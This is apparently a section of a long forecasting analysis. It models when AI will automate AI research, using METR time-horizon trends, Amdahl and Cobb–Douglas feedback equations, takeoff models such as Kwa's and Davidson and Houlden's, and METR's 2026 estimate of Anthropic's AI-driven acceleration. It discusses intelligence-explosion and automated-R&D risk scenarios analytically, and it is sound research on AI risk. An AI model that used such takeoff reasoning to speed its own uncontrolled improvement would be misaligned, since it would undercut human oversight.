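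The 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. OpenAI's frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the ECI, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. By Naam's rule of thumb, that implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. Horizons on real work therefore grew more slowly than the benchmark implies at both success rates, but only slightly more slowly at 50%. Both 80% figures are well outside the range of task lengths used in this calculation, so success rates on shorter tasks could change them considerably.

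### Where the gap could come from

The two horizons grow at different rates because the success curve became flatter. That can happen when many failures have little to do with a task's length. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible as written. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which makes the measured 80% horizon five times shorter on METR's typical curve. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect for OpenAI, but small errors in it can change the result a lot.

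The human times also differ. METR's are for a newcomer to the project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimated times are for its own researchers, the same task can count as ten hours on METR's scale and one hour on OpenAI's. That alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, and the delay from 20 months to seven. Naam mentions this difference but stresses that the gap is larger than tenfold.

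It isn't clear whether OpenAI's times are expert times. In its September edition, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), the company sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Naam is therefore comparing METR's largely measured times with OpenAI's estimates.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they hand over only work they expect agents to manage, the success rate overstates how well agents would do on research as a whole. If they shift towards harder work, the overall rate can hide much of the agents' improvement. Suppose success on routine tasks rises from 40% to 60% and on hard tasks from 10% to 30%, while the routine share of tasks falls from 80% to 50%. Overall success rises from 34% to 45%, but with an unchanged mix it would have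 reached 54%. OpenAI warns that a changing mix may instead explain part of the improvement it measured.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 58% of requests for analysis, 43% of requests to build research infrastructure, and only 25% of requests to write code for running models. This supports Naam, because a company can't dismiss its engineers while agents fail at most of one essential job. The article also reports that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. In OpenAI's September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

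These data don't include a human success rate on the same requests. A new engineer who received an ambiguous message and couldn't ask questions would fail fairly often too. Without that comparison, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes shows how often researchers can leave an agent alone, but not how far the agent is from replacing a person.

### Allowing for the gap once

A modeller who accepts some version of Naam's gap can account for it by lowering the starting horizon or raising the threshold, but doing both counts it twice. A long threshold may already allow for the gap. Naam notes that the AI 2027 forecasters knew performance on real work could lag well behind METR's measurements. If the gap is a factor of 33, Kokotajlo's old requirement of three years on the benchmark corresponds to about one month of real work, and his new requirement of one year to about 60 hours.

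If the gap is large, a requirement of several years may be reasonable, even though it looks excessive when read literally. The one-month threshold that Kwa and colleagues preferred would then correspond to only five hours of real work, which is too little for research automation and would make the forecast too early. If expert times account for a factor of ten of the gap, the same month corresponds to about 50 hours and is easier to defend.

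Researchers could measure the size of the allowance with a fixed set of real tasks. METR (2025) assembled 18 issues from two large software projects, which the projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve. If newcomers to the projects and agents worked on the same issues, and maintainers judged the results without knowing whose they were, the newcomers' times would show how much of the gap comes from expertise, and their success rate would be a fair standard for the agents. Repeating the exercise with each new model would show whether the gap is growing, which matters more for the forecast date than its present size.

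## Adding the stage in which AI speeds up AI research

The baseline approaches its threshold at a fixed pace, which leaves out the effect of AI systems on the research that produces later ones. AI companies already use AI to write code and run experiments. A model can leave out this effect in three ways, and each makes the forecast too late for different milestones.

Some models leave out AI's effect on research before the milestone. Their dates are too late for any milestone that comes after AI has begun to speed up research, and the error usually grows with the distance to the milestone. METR objected to the same omission when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR said this argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, but it still agreed with the conclusion for Claude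 Opus 4.6, partly because of its own evaluations.

Other models stop at the automated coder. This doesn't make their date for the automated coder too late, but it leads to an error when someone dates a later milestone by adding the time it would take at today's pace. Suppose going from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take two years at today's pace. If research runs three times as fast once the automated coder exists, that step takes eight months, and a forecaster who adds the full two years gets a date 16 months too late.

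A model can also include the feedback but limit it, by never letting AI automate all of research or by leaving out improvements in research judgement, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Forecasters often call this skill research taste. The limit hardly affects the date when AI does half of AI research. It has a far larger effect on the date when a superhuman AI researcher arrives and on the length of the takeoff, because by then the few tasks still left to people determine how fast research goes.

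### What a rising pace saves

At a four-month doubling time, the baseline needs 29.5 months to reach 2,000 hours. If the pace itself doubles every *D* months, then *N* months of progress at today's pace take

$$t = D\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{N\ln 2}{D}\right)$$

months. With *N* at 29.5 and *D* at 12, this gives 17 months. The same calculation works for the original doubling time of 207 days, where *N* is about 50 months.

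| Pace of progress | From a 4-month doubling time | From a 207-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 29.5 months (July 2028) | 50 months (April 2030) |
| Doubles every 24 months | 21 months (November 2027) | 31 months (September 2028) |
| Doubles every 12 months | 17 months (July 2027) | 24 months (January 2028) |

These savings don't require an explosion, since progress in the 17-month case is 2.7 times as fast as today when the horizon crosses the threshold. The feedback saves about a year if the threshold is 29.5 months away at today's pace, and over two years if it is 50 months away, because the feedback has longer to build up.

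Making each doubling of the time horizon 10% shorter gave nearly the same date as a pace that doubles every 24 months. A modeller who includes both effects needs separate evidence for each.

### From automated tasks to faster research

The mechanism starts with *f*, the share of research work that AI can do. In Kwa's formula, this speeds up research labour by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and first used it for programs in which only some parts can run faster. The formula assumes that AI does its share in almost no time, so people can spend all their time on the rest.

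Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster labour speeds up research by a smaller factor. Many models combine the two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas formula:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

*R* is research output, *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is the available compute. The exponents *α* and *ζ* are the percentages by which output rises when labour and compute, respectively, rise by 1%. Thomas Kwa's parameter ranges imply an *α* between about 0.1 and 0.35, with 0.21 near the middle.

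| Share automated | Speed-up of labour | Speed-up of research, *α* = 0.21 | Speed-up of research, *α* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.6 | 5.0 |

A modeller who treats a tenfold uplift as tenfold faster research will therefore forecast a date that is far too early. Company accounts could help modellers estimate the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company that divides its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of training leading models, which is close to the top of Kwa's range.

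The last step is from research output to better software, meaning algorithms and training methods. If *S* is the efficiency of the software, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R\,S^{\,1-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{R}{S^{\beta}}$$

As in the earlier equation for algorithms, *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* at 0.65, each doubling of *S* raises the research output needed to keep up the same growth rate by 57%. A one-off doubling of research output therefore doubles the growth rate only at first. Growth eventually returns to its old rate, leaving software 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. If software improves fivefold a year, that is a lead of about eight months.

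The timeline model behind AI 2027 included feedback from AI speeding up AI research but left out diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled research output permanently doubled the growth rate. This replaced a late bias with an early one. In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters added diminishing returns and also lowered the speed-up they expected before the automated coder. Together, the two changes moved the median about two years later with Lifland's parameters.

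These formulas also show what it would take for the pace to double every 12 or 24 months. On Kokotajlo's estimates, coding uplift rises from 2 to 20 in 21 months. If all research labour speeds up by that much, research output doubles every 25 months with an *α* of 0.25 and every 13 months with an *α* of 0.5. Both figures cover only the effect of faster labour on software research, leaving out diminishing returns, which slow progress, and the growth of compute, which adds to it. The 17-month case, in which the pace doubles every 12 months, is therefore optimistic. The 21-month case, in which it doubles every 24 months, is closer to what common estimates of *α* support.

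### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, combines these equations with a rule for how automation spreads:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS)-\ln E_{1/2}]\big)$$

The product *CS* is effective compute, and *E*₁/₂ is the level at which AI can do half of AI research. The function *σ* is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for success rates. The parameter *v* sets how quickly progress turns into automation. For the automated share of AI research to rise from 50% to 73%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*).

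| Quantity | Kwa's range or path |
|---|---|
| Growth of *S* in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, *α*/(*α* + *ζ*) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| *α* + *ζ* | 0.8 to 1 |
| *β* | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double yearly until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

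Kwa calls these values educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. His median date for 99% automation is mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another, and he puts little weight on the exact date.

A single run with every range at its midpoint reaches 99% in January 2033, close to Kwa's median. Freezing the term 1/(1 − *f*) at its January 2026 value, so that further automation no longer speeds up research, moves the date to October 2033. In this model, the whole feedback loop therefore brings the date forward by only about nine months, or by 14 months with labour's share and *α* + *ζ* both at the top of their ranges.

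The time saved is small because research output also depends on compute and because ideas get harder to find. In the midpoint run, automation makes labour 62 times faster between 2026 and the 99% date, but this multiplies research output by only 2.4. Meanwhile, the growth of compute and staff slows after 2029. Software improves fivefold a year at the start but only 2.7-fold during 2032, so the feedback from automation only partly offsets the slowdown.

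Kwa's ranges rule out self-sustaining acceleration. When *f* is close to 1, 1/(1 − *f*) grows in proportion to *S*^*v*. If human staff and compute stay constant, the growth rate of software is then proportional to *S*^(*αv* − *β*). Since *αv* is at most 0.23 and *β* is at least 0.3, the exponent is always negative and growth slows as software improves. This result isn't evidence against a takeoff, because it follows from assumptions that Kwa deliberately made cautious.

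His assumption that AI never automates everything has a much larger effect on late milestones. In the midpoint run, automation passes 95% in spring 2030 and then takes nearly three years to reach 99%. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability. If such a curve applied to all research in the midpoint run, AI would finish automating it in mid-2030. If the curve levelled off at 101%, full automation would come around the end of 2032. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but this number affects the date of full automation more than whether the model has any feedback before then.

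His other two cautious assumptions, about superexponential growth and about replacing scarce human work, also make his dates later. But the Cobb–Douglas formula makes them earlier because it puts no upper limit on what extra compute or labour can achieve.

Kwa found that the date depends most on *β* and *v*. A *β* of 0.9 moves it to 2034, and it falls after 2036 only if *β* is high and automation is slow. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. That is a strong claim for a model with guessed inputs, and Kwa doubts that anyone can back-test the model, since AI automated little research before 2025.

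### Models that go past the automated coder

The AI Futures Model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, and its date comes from extending METR's time horizon trend to a chosen threshold, with adjustments for compute, staff and AI's help along the way. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher, whose research judgement matches that of the best human researcher. The third covers how quickly AI improves itself after that, when a company no longer needs human researchers. Kwa merges coding and judgement into one share *f*, so he regards his model as forecasting when AI automates research, not how fast the takeoff is.

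Better judgement gets more out of each experiment, so it works much like extra compute for experiments. The AI Futures team therefore tested whether improving judgement alone could keep progress accelerating, without more compute or better coding. With Lifland's median parameters it could not, because each doubling of AI's research uplift took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings got faster. Takeoff can still be fast in the other 62%, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

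Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE start from the compute needed to train a capable enough system, as Bio Anchors did. In both, automation increases with effective compute, from the level at which AI can do 20% of research tasks to the level at which it can do all of them. The Full Takeoff Model adds spending and research on better chips. GATE adds the wider economy, where AI raises output and the proceeds buy more compute. Chip factories take years to build, so these feedback loops matter more for milestones in the 2030s than for one in 2028.

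Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the point where AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They keep compute constant and let research labour grow in proportion to *S*. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes

$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}, \qquad r=\frac{p}{\beta}$$

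times as long as the one before. Here *p* is labour's exponent after allowing for researchers who duplicate each other's work. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. With *p* at 0.3 and *r* at 1.2, their median, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. They also assume that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit, and they lower *r* as it gets closer.

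Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that this process compresses more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten. Their assumption about the initial speed-up alone gives nearly the same numbers. They give it a range of 2 to 32, with equal probability for each doubling. Since they attribute half of past progress to software, compressing three years into one requires software to advance six times as fast as before, and compressing ten requires 20 times. The chance that the initial speed-up exceeds 6 is 60%, and the chance that it exceeds 20 is 17%. Their forecast therefore depends mostly on the initial speed-up, which they estimate from surveys of researchers, lists of possible gains and a Cobb–Douglas formula. They describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

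| Model | Where automation starts and ends | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | From today towards 100%, which AI never reaches | Grows along a fixed path |
| AI Futures Model | From today to full automation of coding, then of research judgement | Grows along a fixed path |
| Full Takeoff Model | From 20% to 100% of research tasks | Grows with spending and research on chips |
| GATE | From 20% to 100% of research tasks | Grows as the economy pays for more |
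| Davidson and Houlden | Complete from the start | Constant |

Only the first two models are relevant to the date of the automated coder. Davidson and Houlden's model can't give that date, but a forecaster can use it to add the later milestones that a model of the automated coder leaves out.

### Work that AI cannot do

Many economists expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit the gains from automating the rest. Amdahl's law is the strictest form of this objection, because under it extra automated work can't make up for the tasks that remain. Real research allows some substitution. A team with unlimited automated coding might run many simple experiments instead of relying on an expert to design one very carefully.

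Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, replaces Amdahl's law with a more general limit. However much AI labour is available, it can multiply research labour by no more than

$$(1-f)^{-\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

where *s*, the elasticity of substitution, is 0 if one task cannot stand in for another at all. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE. The AI Futures Model's median for coding tasks corresponds to about 0.33.

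| Share automated | *s* = 0 (Kwa) | *s* = 0.33 | *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 370 |

The choice hardly matters at 25% automation, but at 90% it changes the limit 37-fold. The choice therefore has little effect on when a takeoff starts but a large effect on how fast it goes. Reaching the larger limits also takes a lot of AI labour, because a company that automates more tasks with a fixed number of chips has to spread those chips over more work.

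For this reason, Tadepalli sets two conditions for progress to keep accelerating with constant compute and staff. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and its running cost has to fall quickly enough. In simulations that span the published evidence, both conditions hold in 49% of cases, and the running cost is the tighter limit in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out compute for training and experiments. Even so, the result weakens the common argument that acceleration can't sustain itself until AI has automated everything.

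AI may also help with only some parts of building a model. Suppose a model's running cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI improves only one. Once that process costs almost nothing, improving it further barely lowers the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which the pace of progress rises and then falls back. A modeller who measures the pace during a spurt and assumes it will continue will forecast a date that is too early.

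### Experiments that need computing power

A company with a thousand times more research labour but the same chips can't run a thousand times more experiments. How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace compute. The Cobb–Douglas formula lets labour replace compute without limit, though with diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Model, the two are slightly complementary, which sets a maximum on what labour can achieve alone. The table assumes a labour share of 0.25.

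| Research labour multiplied by | Cobb–Douglas | Slight complements | Strict complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 900 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 6.8 | 1 |

The first two formulas differ little until labour has grown about a hundredfold. This supports Kwa's defence of his choice, since he finds that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 in the period he models. The choice matters more for the 900-fold increase that Davidson and Houlden study.

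If labour and compute are strict complements, faster labour adds nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu found that the limited data available support opposite conclusions depending on the model. Labour easily replaces compute in their baseline model, but hardly at all in the version where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

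Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and more research could improve those predictions. A modeller should therefore give some weight to the strict case, in which research speeds up only as fast as compute for experiments grows. In that case, leaving out feedback from AI labour doesn't make a model's forecast too late.

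### Ideas that get harder to find

If *β* is high, AI has to supply ever more research to keep progress steady. Researchers often measure this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI has automated all research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of *r* as 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

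Using estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, *r* would be only about 0.3. Much of the disagreement is over how much past progress came from staff and how much from compute. Tadepalli's own estimate of 1.07 comes from dividing the growth in AI's efficiency by the growth in research staff, as if staff alone had produced it. Kwa attributes at least 65% of the progress to compute, so adding labour achieves less in his model. Companies expanded their staff and compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

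Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by asking how much research effort must rise with each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}}\times\;\varepsilon\;\times\underbrace{6.5}_{\text{capability gained from better algorithms}} > 1$$

so *ε*, the rise in research effort per point, has to exceed about 15%. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025, that is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value may be lower still, but they also expect it to rise as AI gets better at research.

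A forecast date can be too late even if this condition is never met. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes research productivity from the strength of its feedback. Higher productivity brings capabilities sooner without making progress self-amplifying. Growth can't accelerate by itself in Kwa's model either, but the feedback still shortens the timeline by nine months. Objections that rule out an explosion therefore don't justify leaving the feedback out of a timeline model.

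None of these equations includes the time a training run takes, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more for the largest models. At the end of the 17-month path, the time horizon doubles every month and a half, so each new training run would have to produce at least two doublings. Companies can improve a model between runs with further training, and more efficient methods could shorten the runs. If neither helps, the 2,000-hour system would not exist until the next run finishes, which would delay the July 2027 crossing by up to about three months.

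## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research now

A model with research feedback needs a starting value for how many times faster AI already makes overall progress. Thomas Kwa had to guess how much research AI was doing in January 2026, because outsiders had no good way to measure it. Later that year, METR investigated this inside Anthropic.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's team worked for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its findings on 5 November. According to the list Zvi reproduces, the team saw benchmark scores for internal models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

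The main published result is that progress on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks. After weighing everything it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

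These figures describe the acceleration, whatever its cause. METR, which had ruled out faster growth in training compute, tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help. If progress is *a* times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, the pace multiplier is

$$m = 1 + s\,(a-1)$$

An acceleration of 1.9 and a share of 80% give a multiplier of 1.7. Both inputs are uncertain, so the range around the multiplier is wide.

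| Acceleration | AI accounts for half | AI accounts for 80% | AI accounts for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

The 80% figure applies only to October 2026. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution had grown since. The baseline model starts in February 2026, so it needs a lower multiplier than a model that starts in October.

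Anthropic estimates a similar speed-up in its own work. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Luisa Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up below 2x, and that METR calculated 1.97x from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

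In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a later filing said it had. This is limited confirmation of the 1.7 figure, because Anthropic was looking at much of the same data as METR and based its statement partly on what it expected from its next models. The threshold also required only that AI be a plausible cause.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

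The philosopher Toby Ord attributes part of the recent rise in the same benchmark scores to a one-off jump from Claude Mythos's much larger training run. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, his estimate implies that roughly eight points of the past year's gain came from the jump and won't recur every year. If AI still accounts for 80% of the speedup, the pace multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.3.

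Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were just the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and the team still disagreed. Outsiders can't check Shlegeris's reply, but it gives them a reason to trust METR's judgement somewhat more than the published chart alone would justify.

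Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

The estimate may also be too high because Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. If its normal pace was 25% higher, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, which would explain METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

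The AECI is also built from tasks that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have sped up less, as Naam's figures for real research tasks suggest. But METR saw signs that the index sometimes understates progress. For instance, scores on mathematics tests are not rising much faster than before, even though AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades.

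METR's evaluations of public models provide some evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Such evaluations measure what the models can do, but not how much time they save a company.

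### Why uplift has to be larger than the pace multiplier

A pace multiplier of 2 can't be compared directly with reports of engineers who get several times as much done, because the multiplier measures the pace of progress and the reports measure individual output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. She now works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

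Progress in effective compute comes from better algorithms and from more training compute, and researchers who work faster speed up only the algorithms. Suppose algorithms accounted for a share *w* of earlier progress. To raise the overall pace by a factor *m*, they have to improve *x* times as fast, where

$$x = 1 + \frac{m-1}{w}$$

For a doubled pace, *x* is 3 if algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds.

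With *α* again as labour's exponent in the Cobb–Douglas formula, the uplift in labour has to be

$$u = x^{1/\alpha}$$

Cotra treats labour and compute as about equally important, so *α* is one half and the uplift is the square of *x*. Her range of 2 to 3 for *x* gives an uplift of 4 to 9. The uplift depends heavily on *α*, as the table shows for *w* equal to one half.

| Pace multiplier | Algorithms improve | Uplift needed, *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.35 | *α* = 0.21 |
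|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 | 3.8 | 9 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times as fast | 5.8 | 12 | 65 |
| 2 | 3 times as fast | 9 | 23 | 190 |

The last column uses a value near the middle of Kwa's range. At that value, METR's central estimate would require AI to make researchers 65 times as fast, far more than anyone at Anthropic claims. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment, or METR attributes too much of the speed-up to AI. A modeller who adopts the 1.7 therefore has to check whether the rest of the model can produce it.

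These uplifts are enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and AI doubles that rate for six months. The algorithms are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been without the speedup. With *β* at 0.65, keeping up the doubled rate takes 43% more research output. With *α* at one half, the uplift has to rise from 4 to about 8. After allowing for this effect, Cotra roughly estimates an uplift of about 10.

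The same formula can test whether higher spending alone explains Anthropic's faster progress. If algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, moving at 1.9 times the earlier pace requires 2.8 times the research output expected from the old trend. With *α* at 0.35, achieving that through hiring alone would take about 19 times as many researchers as the trend, which is not feasible. With an exponent of 0.65 for compute, achieving it through more experiments alone would take nearly five times as much compute as the trend.

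A mixture of extra compute and extra staff is more plausible. A company with three times the experimental compute and twice the staff that its trend implied would get 2.6 of the 2.8. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so it might have been able to afford both. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself rule this out, because experiments and salaries are separate expenses. METR saw staff numbers and compute data for several areas and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasoning. If Anthropic publishes how its staff and experimental compute grew, outsiders will be able to run the test.

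### What researchers report about themselves

Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra points out that 12 is close to her estimate of 10. The agreement is less impressive because other reasonable values of *α* give results from 6 to 65 for METR's central multiplier.

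METR considered the 12 to be very weak evidence. Much of it came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. Also, one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, an engineer may write code much faster but still wait just as long for a training run.

People can also mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes reading an earlier claim of a fourfold gain strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Cotra's uplift of 10 also has this strict meaning, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed for everyone else. That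 is worth much more than having ten times as many staff, because ten people who share a problem have to coordinate.

Better surveys can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little information about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

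METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A preliminary look at what respondents had published also suggested that the highest answers were too high.

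Respondents expected uplift to grow more slowly than it had before. While uplift rose from 1.3 to 2, uplift minus one doubled about every seven months. The expected rise from 2 to 2.5 implies a doubling time of 20 months. Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder by May 2028 assumed a doubling time of five months. If the respondents' expectation applied at AI companies, that forecast would be several years too early. But not all respondents were AI researchers, and they may have underestimated how useful their next model would be.

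Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had earlier. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain because it measures quantity, not quality. An AI may also write 300 lines where a person would have written 50.

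### Why a controlled experiment came out too low

An experiment that compares developers with and without AI should avoid both inflated impressions and inflated line counts. METR has run such experiments with open-source developers, and the results included the low uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues considered as starting values. But METR could no longer recruit a fair comparison group. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that developers had come to rely on AI so much that they declined to work without it.

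This dropout makes the estimate too low, because the developers and tasks that drop out are the ones AI helps most. Take ten tasks that would each need ten hours without AI. AI triples the speed on five of them and raises it by 10% on the other five, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, an uplift of 1.6. If developers keep four of the first five tasks out of the experiment because they don't want to risk doing them without AI, the remaining six take 60 hours without AI and 49 with it. The measured uplift is then 1.2.

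Changes in how people work cause another error. A developer who runs three agents at once and finishes three tasks in three hours may record three hours for each task, though each took an average of one hour of the developer's time. METR believes that AI's benefit to developers is growing, but says that this experiment can no longer measure it reliably, and is redesigning the experiment.

Bowley doubts that a good controlled experiment is practical now that everyone uses AI. Comparing each new model with the previous one might be easier, since developers who refuse to give up AI may agree to use the older model for a week. Multiplying the gains from successive models would give the total uplift, so three gains of 1.3 each would make 2.2. Small errors would multiply too, and the method can't recover the gain from the first useful model, but it would measure how quickly uplift is growing.

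The experiment probably gives a lower limit on uplift, about 1.2, and self-reports an upper limit, about 12, though the two come from different people at different times. If *α* is 0.35 and algorithms account for half of progress, these uplifts correspond to pace multipliers of about 1.03 and 1.7. The uplift data alone are therefore compatible with METR's central estimate only if the Anthropic staff's reports are close to right. The case for a multiplier well above 1 depends mostly on the measured acceleration and on the evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish.

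### The AI Futures revision

Several forecasters moved their dates because of METR's report. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Five days after the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and gave METR's report as their largest single reason.

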